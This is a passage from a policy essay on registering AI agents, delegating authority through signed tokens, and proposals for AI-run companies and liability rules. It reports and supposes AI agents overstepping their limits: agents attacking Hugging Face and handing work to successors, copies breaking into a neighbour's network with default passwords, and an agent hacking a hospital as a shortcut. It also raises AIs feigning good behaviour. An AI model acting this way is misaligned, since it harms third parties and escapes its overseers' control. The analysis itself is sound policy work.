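Blycha and colleagues deal most directly with agents that other agents create. In their system, each agent has an entry tied to a legally responsible person, and each copy gets a "child entry" when it is made. The original's entry records whether the agent may copy itself, how often, on which computers and for how many generations. A copy cannot have more authority than its parent, and some limits apply to the whole family of copies together. Cancelling the original's authority also cancels the authority of its copies.

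An agent that copies itself in breach of these rules is unlikely to register the copy. Blycha and colleagues therefore want everyone in the system to turn away unregistered copies. They also warn against delay, because agents that start work before registration begins will have no record of who created them, and neither will their copies.

### How authority passes down a chain

Software can also show who authorised a copy of an agent, even if the register has no separate entry for that copy. Agents often log in as their users, so an outside website cannot tell the two apart, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025). An agent could instead present a token, a small digital file that sets out what it may do and on whose behalf.

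Digital signatures make the token hard to forge. The person granting authority signs the token with a private key, which is a long secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the token and whether anyone has altered it since. The public key cannot produce signatures, so it is safe to publish.

Arbel and colleagues apply this to the householder whose agent starts seventeen copies to improve the internet connection. The main agent holds the private key and gives each copy a token. Copy 1 may inspect the network settings but not change them. Copy 5 may research improvement services but not pay for one. Copy 12 may make purchases up to $100. In their version the key belongs to a special kind of company, but the chain could just as well start with a human.

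Suppose copy 12 buys a signal booster for $80, and the householder disputes the charge. An investigator can work backwards:

1. The shop's record of the order includes copy 12's token.
2. The token allows purchases up to $100 and carries the main agent's signature.
3. The register shows that the main agent's key belongs to the householder.

The householder can still complain that the booster doesn't work, but can hardly say that the agent had no authority to buy it. If the booster had cost $140, the shop should have refused the order and would have a weak claim to the money.

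The chain can be longer. If copy 12 starts a sub-agent and gives it a token for $500, the shop checks both tokens and applies the lower limit:

min($100, $500) = $100

Authority can shrink at each step but never grow, so copy 12 cannot make itself richer by delegating.

Copy 12 could still overspend. A limit of $100 per purchase lets it spend $3,000 in thirty purchases. If the householder meant $100 in total, copy 12 could start ten sub-agents, give each a valid token for $100 and send them to ten shops at once. Every shop would see a valid chain of signatures, and the householder would owe $1,000. Somebody has to add the amounts together, as with the ticket tout's 250 accounts. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a system that does this. It reserves each amount against both a per-purchase limit and a total limit, then issues a credential that works only once.

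Signed tokens let one entry in the register cover all eighteen agents. The shop relies on the signature, so it doesn't need to know whether copy 12 is the same agent as copy 5, or whether copy 12 still exists the next day. But evidence of what the copies did is split among the shops and banks that accepted their tokens, so an investigator has to know which ones to ask, as with American banks' separate files on company owners. Copy 1, which deals with nobody outside the house, may leave no trace except in the householder's own logs.

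### Stolen keys and missing credentials

A thief who steals copy 12's token can do only what copy 12 could do, and the main agent can cancel that token without disturbing the other sixteen copies. But the token's signature is still genuine after cancellation, so shops will go on accepting the token unless they also check for cancellations.

Theft of the main private key is much worse. The thief can sign new tokens for any amount, and every purchase will lead back to the innocent householder. Chan and colleagues foresee false accusations of this kind against people who lack the money or expertise to show what went wrong. They advise investigators not to treat an identifier as conclusive evidence.

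Cancelling a stolen key should also cancel every token that depends on it. This gets complicated if one agent works for several people. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that lets a shared agent keep its access as long as at least one independent chain of authority remains valid. An agent may still carry on for some time after losing its authority. Blycha and colleagues would record how long the agent took to stop, so that its principal could show when they acted.

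Owners can also share or discard credentials on purpose. *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that drops an identity with a bad record, but keeps its money and abilities, to a shell company. The paper proposes non-transferable credentials, which would stop an owner from selling an agent's reputation but would not stop Marta Lind from registering an agent in her own name and running it for Victor Hale. The signatures would all be genuine, but they would identify Lind instead of Hale.

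The largest gap in a register is that an agent may present no credential. A token identifies an agent's principal only when the agent needs something from a business that requires a token. In the householder's case, some of the agents got into a neighbouring network by entering default passwords. The network equipment did not require them to identify their principal, so there would have been no token to trace, even with a perfect register.

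### Counting models, providers, instances or principals

The choice of unit determines both the size of the register and what a victim can learn from it.

| What gets an entry | Entries for one householder's agent and its seventeen copies | What an entry tells a victim |
|---|---|---|
| The model | One, shared with everyone who uses the model | Who developed the model |
| The provider that offers the agent | One, shared with the provider's other customers | Which company to ask for its records |
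| Each instance | Eighteen | Which copy acted and which agent started it |
| The principal | One | Who is responsible, if the agent presents a valid token |

Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a register of models in 2023. Developers of the most advanced models would tell the government how much computing power and data they had used, what tests they had run and what risks they knew of. This would help a regulator anticipate developments in AI, but it would do little for the mill with the unpaid bill, since millions of people may use the same model.

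A register of instances gives the most detail and grows fastest. If a million households each had one agent that started seventeen copies a day, a register with a child entry for each copy would receive 17 million new entries daily. That is about twenty times the number of companies that Companies House registers in a year. Software can write entries at that rate, but officials could not check them. A register of principals would hold a million entries and would need a new one only when another household got an agent.

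The principal is usually the most useful unit to record when the aim is compensation. Records of individual instances matter when investigators need to know which copies took part in an incident, as METR did after the Hugging Face attack. Investigators don't need these records to be in a central register, as long as whoever runs the agents keeps them.

### Who can see the name, and who has to register

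Hadfield would keep information about models confidential, because its purpose is to inform the government, but would publish the link between an agent and a responsible person, since anyone might need to sue. Hadfield's later proposal with Hendrycks and Wu has the registry hold the name without publishing it. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive details and release them only through legal process after an agent causes harm. Blycha and colleagues also leave names and commercial terms out of the public record. If names are sealed, a victim depends on how readily the registry discloses them, much as European journalists depend on how registrars interpret "legitimate interest".

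Pseudonyms also make it harder to count one person's agents. A ticket seller who sees 250 different identifiers cannot tell whether they belong to 250 fans or one tout. The registry could tell the seller whether the agents share a principal without revealing a name. A seller enforcing a limit per customer would find this more useful than the agents' profiles.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu make verification optional and say their scheme needs no new law. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments, concentrated on large payments and services that let an AI contact people. A business could limit how often agents without an identifier use its service, but should still admit them. These modest schemes are easy to start. Honest users may join to gain access or trust, but fraudsters will stay out unless they lose something by doing so.

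Hadfield proposes compulsory registration. Hadfield argues that a private registry can set rules for the businesses that join it but cannot settle the rights of outsiders. For example, someone whose router an agent attacks has never agreed to any registry's terms. Registration could be enforced only if the people who deal with agents checked that they were registered. Cancelling an agent's entry would then cut it off from paying customers.

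Even if registration is compulsory, one person could register a thousand agents under invented names. Making identities expensive could discourage this. The IETF, which develops technical standards for the internet, hosts a draft under which each identity in the top tiers needs its own physical device, attested by the manufacturer. If a device cost $20 (an invented figure), the million Moltbook accounts that Gal Nagli's agents opened would have cost $20 million. An honest household might need only one device, because its main agent could issue tokens to its copies.

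### What was in place by late 2026

Payment companies had moved fastest. *Provable Authority* lists three published protocols. Google's protocol has the user sign a mandate tied to the details of a transaction, OpenAI and Stripe's standardises how agents check out, and Visa's lets a merchant authenticate an agent. Large employers could also manage their own agents' identities with products such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID.

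There was less agreement on how to record a chain of agents. Agents mostly communicate through two protocols, one for using tools and one for talking to other agents. *AIP* (2026) found in March that neither protocol could check an agent's authority when it handed a task to another agent, or record the handover. It listed seven properties that agent identity needs, and no system it surveyed had more than four. *AI Identity* (2026) reported in April that a project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had identified the lack of a standard format for these chains as an obstacle to adoption by businesses.

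Voluntary registers have at least been designed. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* specifies a register on a public blockchain that gives each agent an identifier and links it to a file describing the agent, with a separate register for its reputation. The specification describes the identifiers as "censorship-resistant", which protects users from arbitrary exclusion but would presumably also make it hard for a regulator to remove a fraudster's entry. The IETF document is also a draft, not an adopted standard.

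A bill in the US Congress would create a compulsory register of AI agent providers. The June discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), covers agents that act for users on online platforms with more than 50 million American customers. Providers, including people who run their own agents, would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission before their agents could use the access that the bill guarantees. The Commission could remove a provider whose agents broke the rules. An agent would need its user's express permission to pass authority to another company's agent, although the draft appears to leave it freer to use copies run by the same provider. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

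Elsewhere, people mostly called for standards. Blycha and colleagues report that three British AI researchers wrote to their government in October, asking for standards that would let an agent "prove whom it acts for and show the limits of its authority". That month, an Australian parliamentary committee called for more oversight after an agent accessed health insurance data without authorisation.

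### Privacy and cost

Chan and colleagues point out that the times and details of an agent's activities may be enough to identify its user, even without a name. Businesses could follow an identifier from site to site, as they follow people with cookies, and try to influence the agent's purchases. They could also rank users and refuse service to those whose agents resemble a fraudster's. A government might force a registry that holds names to hand them over, and hackers might steal them. These dangers are greater than with a company register because a personal agent may shop, read and write messages for its user all day.

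Hadfield and colleagues accept that identity checks would also burden people who have no agent, since they might have to prove that they are human. They want registries to collect little data, with clear rules on its use. But each extra fact in an agent's profile helps somebody decide whether to trust the agent, so there will be steady pressure to collect more.

Keeping the entries accurate also costs money. Under Warner's draft, a provider could register by vouching for itself, and the Commission would have up to 180 days to evaluate the registration. An agent's model, instructions and tools may all have changed by then. Chan and colleagues noted in April 2024 that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the accompanying safety document. A register that linked to that document would have given its readers outdated information. Company registers already struggle to keep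 ownership records accurate, even though owners change much less often than agents do.

### Would existing software and law be enough?

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, think most of the controls for ordinary commerce are already in place. They disagree with Arbel and colleagues about penalties. The law disciplines human agents by making them pay for disloyalty or overreach, but Desai and Riedl argue that software does not understand liability as a person does, so it is better to restrict what the software can do.

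Most of that restriction comes from application programming interfaces, or APIs, the fixed formats in which one program sends requests to another. To buy a record player, an agent has to send the shop's API a product number, an address and payment details in the right form, and the shop's software has to get approval from the bank. Each business involved can refuse the purchase.

In their example, an agent finds a historian called Marla a record player for $399, within her $500 budget. If she has asked her bank to alert her to any charge over $250, she hears about the purchase and can object. She can also dispute the charge later. Another time, she forgets to set a maximum price for a rare book, and two sellers' pricing programs have driven the price up to $24 million. The agent tries to buy it, but the card company declines the charge because it exceeds her credit limit. If a company's agents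 made many such mistakes, sellers would stop accepting their orders.

This is a good argument against building an elaborate new register for shopping. It works partly because Marla's bank has already verified her identity, so her name is on file even though the agent isn't registered anywhere. A card limit would also catch the ten sub-agents that each spent $100, if they all used the same card.

The protection is weaker outside the card system. Hadfield and colleagues point out that cryptocurrencies have no built-in identity check and no way to reverse a payment. For harms that involve no purchase, such as disinformation, Desai and Riedl rely largely on developers training their models to refuse. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a leading developer, and they acted without first getting permission through an API.

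Desai and Riedl also discuss OpenClaw, a program that runs an agent on the user's own computer and can carry out any command the user could type. In the case studies they cite, malicious people started all of the harmful behaviour. If that pattern holds, investigators will mainly need the names of those people, who have the least reason to register.

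## Would giving AI agents their own companies help or make evasion easier?

A victim who finds the right name in a register still has to collect the money, so three recent proposals would give AI agents companies that can hold assets and pay damages. Arbel and colleagues call theirs the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Delaware's Secretary of State and the company Norm Ai proposed an "artificial intelligence company" in July 2026, and Argentina's government sent Congress a bill on automated companies in May 2026. All three could also make evasion easier. Copying an agent doesn't divide its principal's assets, but an owner who gave every copy its own company would divide them, much as William Carlton divided his taxis among companies.

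### How an A-corp would work

An A-corp would be a company owned by humans and run by AIs. Like an LLC, it could own property, make contracts and go to court. Its founder would have to disclose its owners, unlike the founder of a Delaware LLC. A change of ownership would take effect only once it appeared in the public record, as with land. Each A-corp would have a unique number, which its agents would present in every transaction.

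The rule on subordinates is stricter than in ordinary company law. A company can sometimes avoid paying for an employee's wrong by showing that the act had nothing to do with the job. An A-corp would not have this defence. The law would not recognise the individual AI, so anything it did with the A-corp's credential would count as the A-corp's own act. But Arbel and colleagues also hold that if the credential was not used, the A-corp has legally done nothing. Read literally, this would let an A-corp deny responsibility for an agent that broke into a router without identifying itself.

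Under the A-corp proposal, owners would have limited liability by default, partly because existing law can already hold them liable if they underfund a company, mix its money with their own or order the wrongdoing. Making owners pay for harm they could not have prevented would not make them more careful. Limited liability could also encourage people to adopt A-corps voluntarily. The proposal allows for unlimited liability if experience shows that owners are paying too little.

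Under the A-corp proposal, the law would eventually require an A-corp for any AI that takes significant actions in public. Businesses would have to check an agent's credential before dealing with it, and those that didn't might share liability for any harm it caused. A voluntary scheme would fail when both sides prefer secrecy, as a money launderer and a shop that doesn't ask questions might.

### Why would an AI protect a company's money?

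Arbel and colleagues base their answer on what AIs need. An agent that manages a warehouse needs stock, money to buy more and enough computing power to run. If its A-corp owns these things and a court takes some of them as damages, the agent is less able to achieve its goals. An agent that foresees this will avoid acts that lead to damages.

They use the same reasoning to decide which AIs make up one actor. Suppose one copy of a model is instructed to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book a flight to Copenhagen. The Istanbul copy controls the A-corp. If it gave the Copenhagen copy full control, that copy might spend the money on the Copenhagen flight, so the Istanbul copy lets it book only the car to the airport. It may give the other copy more control later if their goals prove compatible. Real control would therefore stay with AIs that share a goal, and the law could penalise the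 company without working out how many AIs were inside it.

Some AIs would misjudge their partners and end up competing with them, spending the company's money on conflicting projects until it ran out. Only A-corps with a consistent goal would survive. On this view, an AI that secretly copied itself would gain little, because the copy would have no company and sellers of computing power would prefer customers they could sue.

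This account is plausible for an AI that runs a lasting business, but less so for an agent with a single task. An agent that only has to book a flight may have no further use for its money once the flight is booked, so the threat of losing it has little effect. Selection also has little effect on a company formed to carry out one fraud, because the company succeeds if it closes with the proceeds and never has to compete with better-run companies.

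The human owner is another difficulty. Arbel and colleagues admit in a footnote that an owner whose aims differ from the AI's might take all the company's money as dividends and wind it up. They suggest that a sensible owner might instead pay the AI a kind of salary by letting it spend some of the money on its own goals. But an owner who wants to avoid paying victims has a strong reason to keep little money in the company, even if the AI manages what remains carefully.

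The Hugging Face attack offers some evidence on both sides. The agents treated computing power as scarce, as the argument predicts. But the coordinator that ran short of it passed its work to a successor, so even if each agent had owned its own A-corp, seizing the first coordinator's assets would not have stopped the project.

Others may worry that an A-corp would fund an AI that is only pretending to behave well. Arbel and colleagues reply that such an AI would look for resources anyway, and that a court can find and confiscate what an A-corp owns. That is a fair point about money in the A-corp, but it doesn't cover money the AI has already moved elsewhere.

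### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

The Delaware design relies much more on supervision. In *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) describe a company that an AI agent manages day to day. Nay is Norm Ai's chief executive and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, so this is the sponsors' own account.

Each company would have one member, who would have to keep it adequately capitalised. The member would owe the company's debts only if he failed in that duty or used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law. The company would have to keep a log of its activities. It would also have to tell anyone it dealt with that it was a test entity not endorsed by the state, when the test would end and how to complain.

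A committee would decide whom to admit, so a founder would need to do more than file a certificate and pay $110. Its members would include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, and outside lawyers and technologists. Officials could suspend a company or ask a court to dissolve it. The programme excludes banking and would end after 30 months, when the legislature would decide what to do next.

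Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban would fail because the technology already exists, and that without a lawful option in the United States the activity would move offshore or onto anonymous systems. Company law offers some support for this fear, since founders have long chosen the jurisdiction with the fewest requirements. But the same habit limits what Delaware can achieve, because an owner who dislikes the capital requirement can form an ordinary LLC there and have it use the same agent.

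Evasion could be easier because the sponsors do not say how much capital is adequate and the member can be "a person or an entity". If the member is an LLC with no assets, removing its protection gives the victim nothing. Requiring the member to be a human, or to have money of its own, would close this gap.

The committee would at least prevent anyone from quickly forming a thousand of these companies. That makes the trial safer but less informative. After 30 months, legislators might know how a few carefully chosen companies behaved, but would have learned little about what owners would do if anyone could form one.

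### What Argentina's bill would allow

Argentina's bill to replace its 1972 companies law has no admissions committee. Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by an Argentine law firm, describes two relevant types of company. Any company that operates through AI agents without needing employees could become an automated company, with "Automated" in its name. The bill would also create a company modelled on a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), with shares and rules recorded on a blockchain.

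*Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that human shareholders would be optional. The government's draft from May, *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026), still requires a company to have at least one member who is a person in the legal sense. That person can be another company, and one single-member company can own another. An automated company could therefore have no human shareholder of its own, although this part of the draft does not let software own shares.

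The draft makes an automated company liable, with its own assets, for harm its AI agents cause. Members can lose only what they promised to contribute, even if the company owes wages or taxes. Courts could set this protection aside if somebody used the company to break the law or frustrate other people's rights, and a victim would not have to prove intent to defraud. Judges would have more room to do this than the New York court allowed in *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, but they would have to apply the exception narrowly.

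Its general disclosure rules focus on legal owners. The founding document must identify every member, and for most companies a published notice must also name them. Anyone can read the company's registry file for free. But a member that is itself a company only has to supply its own registration details, and these articles do not require it to name the human at the end of the ownership chain.

Poder Ejecutivo Nacional would ban nominees altogether. If the company could not pay its debts, both the hidden owner and the person who lent their name would be liable for all of them. That would be a severe penalty for people like Marta Lind and Victor Hale, but a victim would first have to discover their arrangement.

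The rules for DAOs are stricter about identity. The founding document must explain how the software ensures that only people who have passed an identity check can acquire or transfer shares. If a later change to the software removes that check, the company must dissolve. A separate bill, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, also covers automated companies and lists the identification of real owners among its subjects.

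According to the legal analyses that Stanciuc cites, a DAO would still need a human representative for acts that require a signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. But the promoter is a limited safeguard, because that liability ends once the company is properly registered and takes over those obligations. Someone injured a year later would have to seek compensation from the company's own assets or show that an administrator had personally done wrong.

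### One company for each risky act

An owner who wants ten agents to do work that might injure strangers could give each agent its own company with almost no assets. Arbel and colleagues consider this possibility only in a footnote, where they reply that every new A-corp would bring registration and capital costs, and that splitting would interfere with the company's own work. They point out that AT&T has not divided itself into millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers. They promise a later answer to the problem of criminals who switch identities, but their chapter on objections doesn't contain one.

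AT&T is typical of large public companies, and White's accounting data support this. Such companies deal repeatedly with customers and lenders who can go elsewhere if a subsidiary looks too poor to keep its promises. The victims of taxi fleets and toxic hazards had no such choice, and the evidence of splitting is strongest in those businesses. An AI agent would have AT&T's reasons to stay in one company if it sold software to regular customers, but the taxi owners' reasons to split if it flew delivery drones over a city.

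AI would also reduce the inconvenience that discourages AT&T from splitting up. A human-run business with a thousand subsidiaries needs accounts for each one and many contracts between them. Software can handle much of that work. The A-corp design also lets one company give a signed token to another. This feature makes A-corps practical, but it would make splitting practical too, because fifty A-corps could cooperate almost as easily as fifty agents inside one.

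Disclosure would help a victim or a regulator see that one person owned all fifty companies. But as Walkovszky's case showed, knowing who the owner is does not by itself let a victim collect from anyone other than the company that harmed them. The law would also need a rule that added the companies' assets together.

How much harm an A-corp could do depends on what people would otherwise use. Owners who want limited liability can already put an agent in an ordinary LLC, so a voluntary A-corp with disclosed owners would be a slight improvement. A compulsory A-corp is riskier. Households and sole traders who use an agent directly now have no company to limit what they owe. If the law required them to use an A-corp and kept limited liability as the default, it would extend that protection to millions of people who hadn't sought it.

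### How much capital would stop the split?

Registration fees alone would deter very little evasion. A Delaware LLC costs $410 in its first year, excluding the registered agent's charges, so forming a company with no assets saves money if it removes more than that in expected liability. An act with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 million of harm has an expected harm of $1,000, more than twice the $410 cost.

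A capital requirement changes the calculation, because a victim can claim the money and the owner cannot use it elsewhere. Let p be the chance per year that a company's agents cause an accident, L the harm, K the required capital, c the yearly cost of the company and r the yearly cost of leaving money idle. If the owner moves the agents from a well-funded company to one that holds only K, he saves

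p × (L − K)

and pays c + r × K. The move stops paying when the two are equal, which happens when

K = (p × L − c) / (p + r)

Suppose an owner with $20 million runs ten agents. Each has a 1 percent chance per year of causing $1 million of harm, and idle money costs the owner 5 percent a year. These figures are invented, except for the Delaware fees. With one agent per company, p is 1 percent, so the threshold is ($10,000 − $410) / 0.06, or about $160,000.

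But the owner does better by putting all ten agents in one thin company and keeping the rest of the money out of it. The chance of an accident is then about 10 percent, and he has to set aside the capital only once. This raises the threshold to ($100,000 − $410) / 0.15, or about $664,000.

| Required capital per company | Owner's yearly gain from ten thin companies | Owner's yearly gain from one thin company |
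|---|---|---|
| $0 | $95,900 | $99,590 |
| $50,000 | $65,900 | $92,090 |
| $100,000 | $35,900 | $84,590 |
| $160,000 | −$100 | $75,590 |
| $500,000 | −$204,100 | $24,590 |
| $700,000 | −$324,100 | −$5,410 |

A minimum of $160,000 would therefore stop the owner from forming a company for each agent, but he would still gain about $75,600 a year from a single thin company. After an accident, the victim would get $160,000 of the $1 million. The number of companies matters less than whether the one that does the dangerous work can pay. Taxi owners had a stronger reason to form many companies, because each taxi was valuable and they could otherwise lose the whole fleet after one accident, whereas an agent needn't own anything.

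The result depends heavily on the cost of idle money. If a company could keep its capital in bonds, reducing that cost to 1 percent, the thresholds would rise to about $480,000 and $905,000. Veil piercing makes less difference. Thompson found a rate of 26 percent for tort cases within corporate groups. Using that rate as the chance of reaching the owner's other assets lowers the $664,000 threshold only to about $593,000.

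The required capital must thus be a large share of the harm a company could plausibly cause. Setting it by the number of agents would not work, because a company with one agent would again need very little. But requiring $664,000 would be unreasonable for a household whose agent buys groceries. Legislators could set the amount by activity, or accept a $1 million insurance policy instead, which would tie up much less money. Some careful people with few assets still could not take part, as Shavell warned about such requirements.

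None of the three proposals gives a figure. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to hold varying amounts, and trading partners to refuse to deal with those that hold too little. This protects a bank or a supplier, but not a bystander hit by a drone, who has no chance to refuse.

### Does a legal person need a human officeholder?

Besides ordering a company to pay, a court may need it to stop what it is doing, hand over its records or explain a payment. Shruti Rajagopalan, who doubts that AIs respond to legal incentives, argued in 2026 that legal personality has always worked through human officeholders whom courts can hold to account. A corporation can't go to prison, but a judge can question its manager and jail a director who ignores an order. On this view, it would be unsafe to give the rights of a legal person to a company run only by AI, because it would have no such officeholders.

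American corporate law largely fits this pattern, since Delaware normally requires a corporation's directors to be human. LoPucki's test company avoided the requirement but still had a human founder. Arbel and colleagues can point out that courts hold companies liable even when nobody knows which employee did wrong. This shows that a court can collect money without finding the guilty individual, but not that a company would obey a court order if nobody in it could go to jail for refusing.

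The A-corp would still have a human owner who could be reached, but an owner is not necessarily an officeholder and may not know what the AI did last week. Requiring a human director would not be enough either if the director were one of the nominees who serve thousands of companies. The officeholder would need access to the company's records and the power to stop its software.

Critics of the Argentine bill have raised similar concerns. Muñoz (2026), in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, reports objections about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs when Federico Sturzenegger, the minister of deregulation, defended the bill at a Senate committee hearing in June. In *Resolución Nº 14*, the senate of Corrientes province also asked its national senators to protect provincial powers, citing the articles on company registries among others. The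 draft would stop registries from adding their own conditions, so a province that noticed hundreds of automated companies at one address might have little power to demand more information.

*Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (Ybarra, 2026) reports that Sturzenegger replied that there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe than others. The Hugging Face attack a few weeks later gave one reason to think they would be, although the agents involved belonged to an ordinary company. A better defence is that the bill keeps more humans involved than its publicity suggested, at least for DAOs, whose administrators must be human.

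The government later made a concession. Ybarra's *El oficialismo saca del congelador el proyecto de ley de sociedades* (2026) reports that the Senate committee resumed its debate in August. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, then announced that every automated company would need a responsible person. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) concludes that this rules out a company with no human involvement. When El Día published that article on 20 August, the bill was still in committee and the new wording was not final.

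Bullrich's change moves towards Rajagopalan's position but may not go far enough. She said physical people would be responsible, but El Día reports that the responsible person could also be a legal person, such as a company, and that the board would need at least one legal person competent to control the automated systems. If that legal person could be a shell company, a judge who wanted to stop the software would still have to find out who controlled the shell.

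## Which controls still work when agents can be copied cheaply?

An owner who gives each AI agent its own company can divide his assets into as many parts as he likes. Suppose Victor Hale has $5 million and runs 100 agents that repair other businesses' software. He puts each agent in its own LLC with $50,000. One agent, looking for a shortcut, breaks into the network of a hospital that has never dealt with Hale. The hospital spends $2 million restoring its records.

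Under ordinary company law, the hospital can claim $50,000 from the LLC that ran the agent, if it can find out which LLC that was. It bears the other $1.95 million itself. Lawmakers could try to prevent this result in four ways:

- **Disclosure.** Hale has to reveal that he is the agents' principal.
- **Aggregation.** The law pools the liabilities and limits of all agents under common control.
- **Gatekeeper duties.** Computing providers, payment firms and online platforms have to check who is behind an agent before they serve it.
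- **Insurance or capital per principal.** Hale needs a minimum amount of cover or reachable money, however many agents he runs.

| Control | The agent's own LLC pays | Hale's other LLCs pay | Somebody else pays | The hospital loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure alone | $50,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,950,000 |
| Aggregation | $50,000 | $1,950,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Gatekeeper duties, if every gatekeeper did its checks | $50,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,950,000 |
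| Gatekeeper duties, if one skipped its checks and shares the liability | $50,000 | $0 | Up to $1,950,000 | Whatever remains |
| $2 million of insurance per principal | $0 | $0 | $2,000,000 | $0 |

Disclosure gives the hospital a name, but the hospital would still have to persuade a court to pierce the veil to reach the other 99 LLCs. If its chance of success were 31 percent, the rate Thompson found in tort cases, it would recover about $655,000 on average. Disclosure helps much more if Hale runs the agents himself, without companies, because a court that held him responsible could then make him pay the full $2 million out of his own money.

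Aggregation undoes the division directly, as enterprise liability does for a taxi fleet. The LLCs together pay $2 million, and Hale keeps $3 million. If three of his agents each caused $2 million of harm, the pool would run out, but each victim would get about $1.67 million instead of $50,000. However, a court can pool only assets within its reach, so if Hale had already moved $4.5 million elsewhere, the hospital would get at most $500,000.

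Gatekeeper duties are mainly useful for prevention. A computing provider might refuse to run the agent, or a payment firm might freeze Hale's accounts before the money leaves. The hospital has another party to sue only if careless gatekeepers share the liability, as Arbel and colleagues suggest for businesses that fail to verify an agent's credentials. A gatekeeper that checked properly but was fooled would owe nothing.

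A $2 million insurance policy covering all of Hale's agents would pay the hospital in full even if every LLC were empty. The law would have to stop insurers from excluding acts that the principal never authorised, because the break-in was such an act. It would also have to set the minimum cover for Hale himself rather than for each agent, since a minimum of $50,000 per agent would give the hospital only another $50,000.

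### Why limits per agent invite splitting

When a limit applies to each agent separately, the total allowed grows with every copy, as it did for the householder whose ten sub-agents each spent $100. Arbel and colleagues give the example of a register entry that lets an agent commit its A-corp to obligations of up to $10,000. A hundred agents with such entries could commit the same A-corp to $1 million.

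Banks have long faced the same problem with cash. An American bank must report a cash transaction of more than $10,000 to FinCEN, and a customer with $50,000 could otherwise avoid the report by making six smaller deposits. The law therefore requires the bank to add together cash transactions on the same business day if it knows they are by or for the same person. Splitting up transactions to avoid the report is also a crime, called structuring, even if the customer earned the money honestly.

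In the best-known structuring case, Waldemar Ratzlaf brought $100,000 in cash to a Nevada casino to pay a gambling debt. The casino told him that it would have to report the payment. It lent him a limousine, and he went from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. In 1994 the Supreme Court ruled for him because prosecutors had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed the requirement to prove such knowledge the same year.

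Prosecutors must still show that the person meant to avoid the report, which would be hard when an agent makes the payments. Suppose a payment platform requires human approval for any payment above $10,000. Hale tells an agent to pay a $60,000 bill by noon, and the agent sends seven smaller payments because that is quicker. Hale did not intend to avoid the check, and prosecutors cannot charge the agent. Applying the limit to the combined payments works better because it requires no proof of intent. The crime of structuring would still be useful against an owner who told his agents to split the payments.

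### What should "common control" mean for agents?

A bank or court can count agents together only if it has a test for which ones belong together. FinCEN addressed a similar question in 2012, when it advised banks to presume that separately incorporated businesses with one owner are independent. A bank may add their cash together if the facts show otherwise, for instance if the businesses share staff and premises or repeatedly pay each other's bills. The presumption would be too generous for agents, because Hale could incorporate all 100 separately and still run them as one business. But checking who pays whose bills would work well for agents too.

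Lawmakers could define common control by the agents' principal, their keys, their funds or their goals. The principal is the natural choice for liability, because that is who the hospital wants to sue. Evidence of who the principal is would include the account that started the agents, the contract with the AI provider and the instructions. If Hale paid Marta Lind to open the account, all of it may point to Lind rather than Hale. A large organisation could also honestly report all the agents it knows about and still leave many out. Blycha and colleagues believe that staff in most organisations now use agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge.

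Shared keys are the easiest to prove. If the digital signatures of 100 agents lead back to one private key, anyone can check the chain. But Hale can make 100 unrelated keys for free, so separate keys are no evidence of separate control. Pearson points out that an agent could also leak its key on purpose, and a signature made with that key would then no longer identify one holder.

Hale would find it harder to hide shared funds. Somebody has to pay for the computing, and he presumably wants the profits. Bank records might show that all 100 LLCs received $50,000 from one account in the same week. That alone wouldn't prove common control, because an investment fund may also send money to a hundred businesses that it doesn't run. Knowing who can take the money out again would reveal more.

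Shared goals come closest to thick identity, but they are the hardest to establish. METR's investigators needed six days and OpenAI's records to work out what the Hugging Face agents were doing together. Agents with different principals can also share a goal. Blycha and colleagues raise the possibility that agents from different organisations will fix prices together. The law could hold both principals liable for the price-fixing without pooling their assets or treating them as one business.

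A workable rule would treat agents as being under common control if the same person can direct them or take the money they make. Proof of shared keys or funds would create a presumption of common control, which the principal would have to disprove. That burden is fair because Hale, not the hospital, has the operating agreements and logs. Other evidence, such as the email server that the Russian oil traders shared, could support the presumption. A fixed ownership percentage would be a mistake because owners would keep their stakes just below it, as they can under the 50 Percent Rule.

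### Customer checks by computing providers

Pearson considers computing the clearest place to demand credentials, because no agent can run without it. The United States has been trying since 2021 to make cloud computing companies identify their foreign customers.

The attempt began with an order that President Trump signed on 19 January 2021. It directed the Commerce Department to propose identity checks because foreign hackers were renting American servers. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI extended the plan to foreign resellers and added reports on foreign customers who train powerful AI models. BIS's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), followed in January. It explains that hackers are hard to track because they can quickly rent replacement servers after an attack. A sanctioned firm gains much the same advantage by forming a new company.

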